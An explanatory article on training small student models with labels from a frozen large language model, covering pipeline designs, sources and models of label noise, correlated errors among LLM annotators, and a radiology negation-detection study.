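# Training small models on a frozen large language model's labels, and how label errors spread through self-training

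## How does a large model label training data for a smaller one?

Pseudo-labelling trains a machine-learning model on examples that no person has labelled. One model, the teacher, assigns a label to each example, and a second model, the student, trains on those labels as though they were correct. The teacher is now often a large language model that follows instructions in ordinary language, and it is called frozen if its weights stay fixed throughout. The student is usually a far smaller model that costs little to run. This saves a great deal of human labelling, but the teacher makes mistakes, and nothing in the training data marks which labels are wrong. The effect of those mistakes depends largely on whether the student's own output is added to the training data.

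Suppose an online shop wants to sort customer messages into four categories: delivery, returns, billing and product faults. It has 200,000 old messages, and more arrive every day. Staff have carefully sorted 600 of them. The shop treats these human annotations, called gold labels, as correct when it evaluates a model. Six hundred examples are few for training a classifier, especially since the shop also needs gold labels for testing. A large language model could sort every message, but the shop would have to keep paying for it as new messages arrive.

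The shop can instead pay to run the large model once, on part of the archive, and train a small model on its labels to do the daily work. Li, Nag and colleagues (2024) built and tested such a pipeline in *Learning with Less*. Their teacher was LLaMA, Meta's family of openly released language models, and their student was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model.

### From the prompt to the test

The teacher receives each message in a prompt that lists and defines the permitted labels. A customer's complaint that the parcel contained the wrong shoes, for example, could count as delivery or returns. The staff who made the gold labels followed some rule for such cases, and the teacher may well apply a different one unless the prompt states it. Prompts often include a few solved examples too. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding examples raised the teacher's accuracy from 53.7% to 67.1% on sentences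 from medical papers, and from 55.2% to 59.3% on Twitter messages sorted by emotion. They took the examples from their labelled validation set, so even a pipeline that trains on no gold labels uses a few in its prompts.

Next the shop queries the teacher. For a text x, Li and colleagues read off the probability that the teacher gives to each permitted label and keep the most probable one:

pseudo-label(x) = the y that maximises p_teacher(y | prompt containing x)

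That largest probability serves as the teacher's confidence. Many commercial models, however, return only text, without probabilities. In *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels*, Chung and Chen (2025) designed their method, ZeroMatch, to need only text. They note that a single labelling pass has the added benefit of sending private data to the remote model only once, instead of repeatedly during training.

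Text answers need parsing because the teacher may reply with "refund" where the list has "returns", a paragraph of explanation, or an invented fifth category. Chung and Chen count hallucinations and out-of-domain responses among the possible failures. The shop's script has to map each reply onto a permitted label or reject it. A carelessly written script that files every unreadable reply under "delivery" creates wrong labels that the teacher never gave.

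Developers can drop labels that look unreliable, most simply by setting a minimum confidence. Li and colleagues use a more elaborate rule that counts an example at a given training step only if the teacher's confidence is high and the student's own prediction is still uncertain. The second condition avoids spending training on examples the student already handles, and doesn't test whether the label is correct.

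Training the student is ordinary supervised learning with the surviving pseudo-labels as targets. Li and colleagues turned classification into a fill-in-the-blank task. RoBERTa receives the text followed by "it was" and a blank, and each candidate word for the blank stands for one label. Using a small student saves computing resources. For example, Chung and Chen trained BERT, which is similar in size to RoBERTa, on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

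Finally, the shop needs its gold labels to test the student. Suppose the teacher is right on 88% of messages and the student reproduces the teacher's label every time. The student then scores 100% against the teacher's labels but only 88% against the gold labels. A student that corrected some of the teacher's mistakes would score lower against the teacher's labels. A test on pseudo-labels therefore measures agreement with the teacher, which is why Li and colleagues kept true labels for their validation and test sets although their training set had none.

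### Hard labels, soft labels and the missing gold label

Given the message "Shoes came yesterday, wrong size, I want my money back," the teacher might assign probabilities of 0.55 to returns, 0.35 to delivery and 0.10 to billing. A hard label keeps only the most probable class, returns, while a soft label keeps all three probabilities. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) defines a pseudo-label as a vector of class probabilities that comes from a predictive model and was not part of the learning problem as given. This definition covers both kinds of label, because a hard label is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

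The choice affects what a wrong label does to the student. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the target q and the student's prediction p,

H(q, p) = −Σ qₖ log pₖ,

where k runs over the classes. With a hard label this reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the chosen class, and it reaches its minimum when that probability is 1. With a soft label the minimum lies at p = q. A wrong hard label thus pushes the student towards complete certainty in the wrong class, whereas a wrong soft label pushes it only as far as the teacher itself went. That favours soft labels, provided that the teacher's probabilities are spread out on the examples it gets wrong. The practical difference may be small. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, found that both kinds worked well for images,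 with a slight advantage for soft labels on unlabelled pictures from outside the task's categories.

Pseudo-labelling belongs for the most part to semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one. The usual objective is a sum,

total loss = loss on gold labels + λ × loss on pseudo-labels,

with λ setting how much the pseudo-labels count. Unlabelled text has other uses as well. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, found that simply continuing a language model's pre-training on the task's raw text often beat elaborate pseudo-labelling schemes, especially when unlabelled data was limited or came from a different domain. If the shop puts some of its 600 gold messages into the training set, it is doing semi-supervised learning in the standard sense. If it reserves all of them for the prompt and for testing,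 the first term of the sum disappears, and every training label comes from the teacher.

This is also where the method parts from classical knowledge distillation, the source of much of the talk of teachers and students. Distillation transfers what a large network has learned to a smaller and faster one, and Kage and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues for it. Most traditional distillation methods, as Li and colleagues point out, work on datasets that already have true labels. The student can then learn from the gold label y and from the teacher's probabilities q together:

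loss = (1 − w) × H(y, p) + w × H(q, p)

The gold label can offset a teacher's error. If the teacher puts 0.9 on a wrong class and 0.1 on the right one, and w is 0.5, the two targets average to 0.55 for the right class and 0.45 for the wrong one. The student therefore still moves towards the correct answer. Without the gold label, the target would be 0.9 on the wrong class.

### Four designs, and where a wrong label gets in

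The simplest design, (a), has the teacher label the data once and trains one student on the result. Li and colleagues' system uses this design, with LLaMA's labels fixed and only the selection of examples varying during training. A label can be wrong because the teacher answered incorrectly or because the script misread the answer. The student may copy these errors and will make others of its own, but its output goes to the shop's inbox and is never used for training.

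Design (b) reduces the number of messages the teacher has to label. The large model labels a seed set of, say, 5,000 messages, a first student trains on those, and that student labels the remaining 195,000 for a final round of training. The student's labels can contain both errors it learned from the seed set and new errors of its own. Suppose that 4% of messages concern gift cards, and that the teacher labels all of these as billing although the shop wants them under returns. The seed set then contains 200 wrong labels. If the student learns the pattern, it produces 7,800 more on messages that the teacher never processed. The error rate is still 4%, but an audit of only the teacher's labels would find at most 200 of the 8,000 errors. An isolated error on one unusual message gives the student much less of a pattern to learn.

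ZeroMatch comes close to design (b), though its teacher labels all the text at the start. In the first stage, the student trains on those labels. In the second, where errors can re-enter, it trains on a few gold labels and its own confident predictions. Chung and Chen warn that, with few gold labels, the student can develop inaccurate predictions, and training on the resulting pseudo-labels can overwrite what it learned from the teacher. They therefore add an extra output layer that keeps learning the teacher's labels while the main output learns from gold labels and its own predictions. Both outputs share the same underlying network, so the teacher's labels still influence the final answer but don't determine it.

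In design (c), each student labels data for the next. The standard form, as Shi describes it, trains a teacher on labelled examples, has it label the unlabelled ones, trains a fresh student on both, then makes that student the teacher and repeats. A frozen language model can be the first teacher, but later rounds don't use it. Errors can re-enter the training data each time a student becomes the teacher. When the first student repeats a mistake it learned from the language model, the second student receives it as an ordinary label, with no sign of where it came from. Kage and colleagues describe this danger as confirmation bias, in which training reinforces predictions that were wrong to begin with.

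How far that goes in practice varies between systems, and one thing to check is whether the student also trains on gold labels. Xie and colleagues ran three such rounds on photographs in a method they called Noisy Student. In every round, the student trained on the human-labelled images of ImageNet, a standard collection, as well as on the pseudo-labelled ones, so each generation had many correct labels to offset the inherited errors. The shop would have no gold labels to train on, because its 600 gold messages are held back for testing.

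In design (d), the frozen teacher checks or rewrites the student's labels in every round before they are used for training, which can remove the student's errors from the data. The teacher may still approve a bad label or replace a good one with a bad one. Repeating the check is of limited help, because a frozen teacher given the same message, proposed label and settings will tend to miss the same mistake again. The shop also pays for the large model in every round, which reduces the saving.

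*ReHear* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a design similar to (d) to speech recognition. A speech model transcribes unlabelled recordings, a language model that accepts audio corrects the transcripts, and the speech model trains on the corrected versions. The corrector is not frozen. In each round, Liu and colleagues fine-tune it on recordings with known transcripts, paired with the speech model's current attempts at them, so that it adapts to the errors it has to repair. They also compared correctors with and without access to the audio, which is relevant to frozen checkers too. On recorded earnings calls, the speech model ended with a word error rate of 7.74% when the corrector worked from the transcript alone and 6.34% when it also used the audio. Training on gold transcripts alone gave 6.76%, so correcting without the audio was worse than using no pseudo-labels.

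Because the teacher's weights are frozen, the shop can audit one model and one prompt, and the findings will still apply when the teacher labels another batch next month. Errors can still spread in designs (b) and (c), because the later labels there come from students, whose weights change with each round of training.

### From self-training to language models as labellers

Self-training, or training a model on its own predictions, is much older than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern. When a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges with probability one to the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher's answers with the machine's own output. This version does not converge to the best detector, but Scudder concluded that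 it performs almost as well in any practical case.

Thirty years later Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to ambiguous words. To separate the botanical and industrial senses of "plant", he collected 7,538 uses of the word and labelled only those that occurred with "life" or "manufacturing", which gave 82 examples of the first sense and 106 of the second, about 2% of the total. A classifier trained on these found further clue words, such as "animal" and "equipment", labelled every use for which its probability passed a threshold, and was then retrained on the larger set. Over twelve words the best version averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same type of classifier trained on hand-labelled text, though the best version also used the tendency of a word to keep the same sense throughout a document.

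Yarowsky's labels were provisional. An example whose probability fell below the threshold went back to the unlabelled pool, which corrected most but not all early mistakes. Certain strong clue words, Yarowsky wrote, "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class". To dislodge them, he widened the stretch of text that the classifier used and varied the threshold at random.

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the method to deep neural networks and gave it its present name. The network treated its most probable class for each unlabelled image as the true label, and recomputed these labels at every parameter update rather than in separate rounds. Their weight in the training loss started at zero and rose slowly, because weighting them too heavily disturbs learning even from the labelled images. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 21.9% to 16.2%.

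Two image-recognition methods then brought large gains. In FixMatch (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), the network labels a lightly altered copy of an image and, if its confidence reaches 0.95, trains to give a heavily distorted copy the same label. With 250 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1%, while plain pseudo-labelling in the same code had 49.8%. Noisy Student (Xie and colleagues), which uses separate teacher and student networks, reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, up from 85.0% for the best earlier model of the same family. Xie and colleagues credit 2.9 points of that gain to the training method and the rest to a larger network. They used a separate teacher because a network that labels its own data is least accurate early in training, when it has the most to learn from those labels.

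A large language model can label data competently without any training on the task. In earlier self-training methods, from Yarowsky to Noisy Student, the first labeller had to learn the task from gold labels or seed words. Chung and Chen note in a footnote that "pseudo-label" used to mean a prediction from a model partly trained on the task's labelled data. They use the term for predictions from a model with no task-specific training.

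Their experiments give a rough estimate of how many human labels a prompt can replace. On Yahoo Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, a semi-supervised method called AdaMatch reached 64.8% accuracy with 250 gold labels, 67.3% with 500 and 69.4% with 2,000. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 68.8% with a prompt and no gold labels, so on this task the prompt replaced somewhere between 500 and 2,000 human labels. On news articles in four categories, AdaMatch reached 88.1% with only 20 gold labels and GPT-4o reached 86.3%, but AdaMatch fell to 85.2% with 40 labels, so a gap of two points means little. Chung and Chen assume that the teacher had not trained on these datasets. Both are public, and if the assumption is wrong, the figures overstate how well GPT-4o labels unseen text. Stronger models have appeared since, however, so the figures may understate what prompting can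 achieve now.

The change also altered the kind of mistakes the first teacher makes. A classifier trained on 250 gold messages makes mistakes largely because 250 is too few, and more labels from the same staff bring it closer to the shop's own rules. A frozen language model's mistakes are more likely to come from a prompt that omits a rule, or from training text in which "returns" has a slightly different meaning. More gold labels don't change its weights, so the shop has to use them to improve the prompt or to train the student directly.

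## Where do the teacher's label errors come from?

The teacher's wrong labels come from the model, the text, the instructions, or the script that reads the model's answers. Sometimes the teacher is right and the gold label is wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting a definition can clarify which messages count as "returns", and a better model may know more, but neither helps when two careful staff members would sort the same message differently.

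### Ambiguous texts, disputed definitions and wrong gold labels

The customer message "I sent the shoes back and you charged me again" could be labelled as returns or billing. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, examined how much ambiguous texts like this explain disagreement between people and models. They took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts per task, and served as the three human coders. Thirteen language models and a pool of crowd workers labelled the same texts using the same written instructions. Apart from one older and weaker model, the language models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The models disagreed with one another mainly on texts that divided the coders. Clearer instructions raised agreement among the humans and between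 humans and models.

The three coders did not discuss hard cases, and they worked from instructions reconstructed from the published articles, so a trained team would probably have agreed more often. The main findings still held in three studies for which Nakamura and colleagues had the original, more detailed instructions.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to calculate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. They used four education datasets with ordered labels, such as a four-level rating of a sentence's grammar. A boundary error lands on the level next to the right one, and a conceptual error lands at least two levels away. Two graduate students labelled a sample under the model's instructions. For each type of error, with h as the humans' error rate and m as the model's, the estimate is

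task-driven error = m × h / (h + m),

and the rest of m counts as specific to the model. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but the task-driven part differed by less than one percentage point. Changes to the prompt barely moved it either.

Some of that stability is built into the formula. If humans err on 20% of items and the model improves from 30% to 20%, the task-driven estimate falls only from 12% to 10%. The formula also uses only error rates, so the estimate would be the same if the humans and the model had failed on entirely different items. Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of individual texts is better evidence that people and models misread the same ambiguities.

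A teacher can also apply a sensible definition that differs from the annotators'. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini sorted history books into 12 categories. It put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East", on the grounds that the religion originated there, but the dataset labels the book "World". A person who had never seen how the dataset uses "World" might well have done the same. The shop's teacher makes this type of error when it files gift-card messages under billing.

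Gold labels contain mistakes too. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that closer agreement with imperfect human labels does not necessarily make a model more accurate. If the shop's staff mislabelled 18 of their 600 messages, a teacher that made no mistakes would score 97%, and one that shared the staff's misunderstanding could score higher.

### Missing knowledge, prompt wording and unreadable answers

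Models have gaps in their knowledge of specialist subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about the Colombian legal system, and the best answered 90.5% correctly. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so most errors came from a shared, plausible answer rather than random guessing. Similarly, models might mistake the name of the shop's discontinued loyalty scheme, which staff would recognise at once, for a product.

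The effects of prompt wording are hard to predict. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divides the variation in a model-based measurement among the items, the wording, the choice of model and their combinations. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings. In a second test, three models judged whether chatbot answers were safe. Wording by itself explained less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall safety score, while the choice of judging model explained 43.8% and the combination of wording and model another 12.4%. A rewording that makes one model stricter can therefore leave another unchanged. Messing also cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points, so a small effect on one task doesn't guarantee a small effect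 on another.

A fifth wording in the MMLU test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ended before giving an answer. Messing excluded that wording. Counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, even though the model's knowledge was the same throughout.

Some pipelines repair such failures. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based annotation and token-augmented modeling for emotional tone classification*, sent posts to their teacher in batches of 20 and, whenever the output was malformed, split the batch and tried again. Refusals are harder to repair. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, got usable answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 for only 69.6% of the queries in one experiment, and attributes the gap to safety filters on questions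 about negative traits. He left the missing answers out, which is sensible for measurement, but a training set built this way would have too few of the examples that the filter blocks.

### Four ways to model the noise

Researchers describe label errors with a few standard noise models, which make different assumptions about how the errors are distributed. In what follows, y is the true class, ỹ is the teacher's label, C is the number of classes and η is the noise rate.

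Under uniform noise, every wrong class is equally likely:

P(ỹ = j | y = i) = η / (C − 1) for each j ≠ i.

With the shop's four categories and a noise rate of 12%, each wrong category receives 4% of a class's messages.

Class-conditional noise allows some confusions to be commoner than others:

P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = P(ỹ = j | y = i) = Tᵢⱼ.

The numbers Tᵢⱼ form the transition matrix, which has one row per true class and one column per label. The row for returns might read 0.02 for delivery, 0.85 for returns, 0.12 for billing and 0.01 for product faults. The model assumes that, within a class, the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the text x. The gift card messages, 4% of all messages, break this assumption. If returns make up 25% of all messages and the teacher mislabels all of the gift card messages but no other returns, the matrix still gives every return, including those about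 gift cards, an 84% chance of a correct label.

Instance-dependent noise drops the assumption and lets the probabilities vary with the text:

P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = Tᵢⱼ(x).

The deterministic model is its extreme case. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable next word. The teacher is then in effect a fixed function,

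ỹ = f(x),

and every Tᵢⱼ(x) is either 0 or 1.

Whether the teacher's answers vary independently determines whether asking it again is worth the money. If each answer were an independent draw with an 80% chance of being right, the majority of three answers would be right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, and more answers would bring this closer to 100%. A fixed function gives the same answer three times, so its accuracy stays at 80%. Raising the temperature doesn't help much when the label is a single word, because the majority of many samples settles on the most probable label, which temperature zero gives anyway. Sampling helps more when the model reasons before it answers. As Messing notes, at temperature zero an early choice of words can commit a long chain of reasoning to an answer that is untypical for the model. A label produced at temperature zero also doesn't show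 how uncertain the model was, which is true of any hard label.

Real systems are not perfectly repeatable. Messing cites a study in which accuracy varied between identical runs at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine points. Variation between runs can also affect many labels together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when he drew each answer independently, but a link appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same solved examples in the prompt. If a shop uses the same examples in the prompt for 200,000 messages, any quirk of those examples is likely to affect labels throughout the archive.

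Instance-dependent noise fits language models best of the four noise models, and the fixed function is a good approximation at temperature zero. Kim and colleagues generated ten noisy versions of a dataset of scientific papers under each type of noise. Uniform noise spread errors evenly over the papers, whereas the language model's errors fell repeatedly on the same ones. On the history books, where 32% of GPT-4o-mini's labels were wrong, a network reached 83.2% accuracy when trained on clean labels, 82.4% with uniform noise at the same rate, and 66.5% with GPT-4o-mini's labels.

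### Accuracy within a single class

A teacher's label errors can be much more common in some groups of similar inputs than in others, even within one class. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured this in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*. They had gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, sort the computer-science papers in DBLP, a citation graph, into four classes. They grouped similar papers into eight clusters, using representations that a separate network had learned without any labels. For papers whose true class was "Database", 64.7% of the teacher's labels were correct overall, but accuracy ranged from 21.6% in the worst cluster to 81.0% in the best.

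In the worst cluster, the teacher did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four classes. A transition matrix would assign both clusters an accuracy of 64.7%, which is 43 points too high for the worst cluster and 16 points too low for the other. The clusters also differed in their most common wrong label. These errors remained even though each label was the majority vote of three answers that the model had reasoned out step by step.

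Thapaliya and colleagues ran the same test on four more datasets: three citation networks and a network of Wikipedia articles (WikiCS). The F statistic in the last column compares the variation in accuracy between clusters with the variation expected from sampling. It would be close to 1 if errors depended only on the class.

| Dataset | Mean accuracy per class | Mean gap between best and worst cluster of a class | F |
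|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 65% | 71 points | 25.8 |
| Cora | 59% | 55 points | 14.8 |
| PubMed | 76% | 14 points | 25.7 |
| WikiCS | 68% | 65 points | 34.2 |
| DBLP | 71% | 62 points | 125.3 |

The gaps overstate the unevenness somewhat, because they compare extremes and some clusters contribute as few as 20 papers of a class, but the F values don't have this weakness. As a check, Thapaliya and colleagues corrupted the labels of another dataset with a fixed transition matrix, and F came out at 1.1. PubMed is the exception among the five datasets. A single matrix describes it fairly well, with a gap of 14 points, although it is large enough for small differences to be detectable. At the other extreme, one cluster in Cora consists almost entirely of a single class, and the teacher labelled none of it correctly. Its labels there were almost unanimous, so consistency among neighbouring papers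 did not reveal the errors.

The annotator, gpt-3.5-turbo, is old, and there is less evidence on newer models. Thapaliya and colleagues repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from a much later OpenAI generation. Overall accuracy rose from about 69% to 77% on DBLP and from 67% to 74% on WikiCS, and changed by no more than about two points on the other three datasets. They report that the newer model still errs unevenly across clusters on CiteSeer and WikiCS, but they don't give accuracies by cluster and did not repeat the breakdown of "Database". They also call the new DBLP labels close to clean, although about 23% are wrong. The 21.6% figure therefore describes gpt-3.5-turbo and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models. The unevenness seems to persist with a newer model on some datasets. Where a much newer model is no more accurate, as on CiteSeer, disputed category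 definitions are a more likely cause than lack of ability, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Errors that lean towards one label

Uneven errors do more damage when they also run in one direction, because they then change the proportions of the labels. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) audited three small open models of about seven billion parameters each on TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. Zephyr labelled 72.9% of the offensive tweets as harmless but flagged only 3.1% of the harmless ones. On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen erred in the opposite direction. Mistral flagged 60.4% of the tweets that were not hateful, and Qwen flagged 53.3%.

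A teacher can label the right number of tweets as hateful and still mislabel many of them. Zephyr labeled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, the same share as the gold labels, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others. The two kinds of error canceled out in the total. A team that compared only the number of messages in each category with its gold sample could approve a teacher like this.

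All three models undercounted opposition in tweets about abortion and labelled too many tweets as taking no position. By the gold labels, 67.5% of the 280 tweets opposed abortion, but Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% as opposed, and Zephyr 27.9%. Kotte tried four prompts, and none corrected all the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's figure to 53.9%, while adding language about safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1%. Kotte suspects the error comes from the training that turns a raw language model into a polite assistant, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the audit to show this.

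Törnberg looked for social bias by changing who a text seemed to be about while leaving the content alone. His two experiments collected over four million judgments from 19 models made by nine organisations. In the first, he put different first names into the same short biographies and asked the models 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the person "aggressive" more often when the name was associated with Black Americans. The difference averaged only 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant for just one model on its own, so the evidence of bias is mostly that nearly all the models differed in the same direction.

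The second experiment used 35 pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. The differences here were far larger. All 19 models were less likely to label the vernacular version professional in tone, by 77 points on average, and 18 were more likely to label it toxic, by 9 points. How much of the 77-point gap counts as error depends on how the codebook defines a professional tone, since it could equate that with standard English. The toxicity gap can't be justified this way, because both versions have the same content.

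On hiring questions, every model rated people with Arab or Black names as more employable than people with white names, but rated writers of the vernacular as less employable. Törnberg attributes this to developers overcorrecting the kind of bias that auditors most often test for.

A shop would struggle to detect the smaller of these effects. If it split its 600 gold messages into two equal groups and half of each group got a certain label, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about four points, more than three times the 1.2-point gap for "aggressive". Across 200,000 messages, though, a gap of that size is a regular pattern that a student could learn.

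The cancer-forum posts that Xu, Wang and colleagues labelled show a simpler shift. Their teacher, gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero, labelled 46.3% of 10,392 posts "very negative", compared with 11.1% in the dataset's original labels. Merging "very negative" with "negative" narrows the gap, but the teacher still labels 75.8% of posts negative, compared with 50.7% in the original labels. Xu and colleagues say the original labels came from the people who wrote the posts. People may well rate their own distress more mildly than a stranger would, so the teacher could be interpreting the posts correctly but using a different scale. A student trained on its labels would learn that scale either way.

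### Do different teachers make the same mistakes?

If teachers failed on different messages, the shop could get more accurate labels by paying for several teachers and taking the majority label. With three independent teachers that are each right 80% of the time, the majority label would be right 89.6% of the time, as calculated above, but if all three failed on exactly the same messages, it would still be right only 80% of the time.

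Real models fall between these cases, fairly close to the second. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that the overlap may grow as models improve.

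Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. For k models whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent votes is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority label was right on 72.0% of items, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent voters with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

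Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and counted the most popular human answer as correct even when it won narrowly. Some of the shared errors therefore come from reading ambiguous sentences the same way, so 2.18 is a pessimistic figure for a task with clear labels. However, the result was much the same on two other datasets, including one where the panel was right 88.7% of the time.

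Whether voting helps depends on which single model it is compared with. In Kohli's main test, the best model scored 71.8%, about the same as the panel, and on the two other datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But finding the best model requires gold labels. The average model in Kohli's main test scored about 67.5%, so the vote scored more than four points higher than a model picked at random would on average.

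This partly explains why other studies report benefits from voting. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that a vote among three models generally improved agreement with human labels on election-related posts, especially when the models came from different families. In Messing's test on 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, averaging the scores of three models over five prompts raised agreement with human preferences to 72.5%, from 67.0% with a single model and prompt.

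More sophisticated ways of combining votes have helped little so far. Many of them assume that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a case with three annotators, two of which share training data and prompt templates. A method that assumes independence counts agreement between those two as separate pieces of evidence, and it produces the opposite label from a method that accounts for the connection. In Kohli's tests, standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when the weights were set using the correct answers.

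A vote can remove errors peculiar to one teacher, such as Zephyr's leniency towards offensive tweets when Mistral and Qwen also vote, but not errors that the teachers share, such as the drift towards neutral labels on abortion in all three or a bias that runs the same way in 18 of 19 models. Shared errors also make unanimity weaker evidence that a label is correct. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong on about one item in eleven.

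## How much of the teacher's error does the student copy?

Radiology reports name many conditions that the patient doesn't have. Hospital software that highlights alarming words will flag "no evidence of dissection" as a torn artery unless it recognises the negation. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, trained small models to recognise negation and compared a radiologist's labels with those of three language models. Their pipeline had a single round, as in design (a), so no student's output went back into the training data.

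Weng and colleagues took 6,000 reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital and used 4,200 for training and 1,200 for testing. The teachers were OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, each with ten solved examples in its prompt. The students were BERT and two related models. There were five sets of labels, one from each teacher and two from the radiologist, one for reports picked at random and the other for reports picked to balance the types of negation. Weng and colleagues trained each student on each set of labels with 28 amounts of data, from 42 reports to 4,200, and used three random draws of reports for each amount, which produced 1,260 trained models.

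They scored the models on twelve alarm words, such as "fracture" and "tumor", using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words marked as negated that really are negated) and recall (the share of negated words that the model marks). Students trained on human labels scored 0.042 higher on average with up to 840 training reports, and 0.022 higher with 1,260 or more. With all 4,200 reports, chosen at random, the scores were as follows.

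| Source of labels | Source's own F1 | BERT | ALBERT | Bio_ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | – | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.972 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.963 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 0.924 | 0.947 | 0.967 |

The radiologist who labelled the training reports also labelled the test reports, so the students trained on human labels could have learned that person's habits. A second doctor relabelled 1,000 reports and agreed almost perfectly (0.957 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The advantage is therefore probably small, but it might still explain those students' lead, which is also small.

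### Why the best teacher didn't train the best students

GPT-5.3 Chat was clearly the best of the three teachers, but BERT did better when trained on Gemma 4's labels. Averaged over the larger training sets, student performance did not differ significantly between teachers.

One reason is that many of the students' errors did not come from the teacher. Weng and colleagues compared two ALBERT models, one trained on the radiologist's labels and one on GPT-5.3 Chat's, and found 29 alarm words that only the second model got wrong. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake on 13 of them. It labeled the other 16 correctly, but on 11 of those the student treated a real finding as negated, which would have suppressed an alert.

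BERT shows the same effect more strongly. GPT-5.3 Chat recognised 97.2% of the negations written in shorthand, such as "(–) Metastasis", in the test reports. BERT recognised 96.8% of them when trained on the radiologist's labels, but only 66.1% when trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's. Weng and colleagues suggest noise in the labels, the information lost in hard labels, and chance variation in training as possible causes. The scoring may also miss some of the noise, because the teacher's score depends on twelve alarm words, whereas the student trains on a label for every word in the report. A teacher could therefore label the alarm words well and still be inconsistent about where a negated passage begins and ends.

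The other reason is that the differences between the three teachers, which all had an F1 of at least 0.95, were too small for the study to measure their effect on the students well. GPT-5.3 Chat beat Qwen3.6-Plus by 0.024, and its students beat Qwen's by 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.028. That interval includes both zero and the full 0.024, so the study doesn't establish that a better teacher fails to produce better students.

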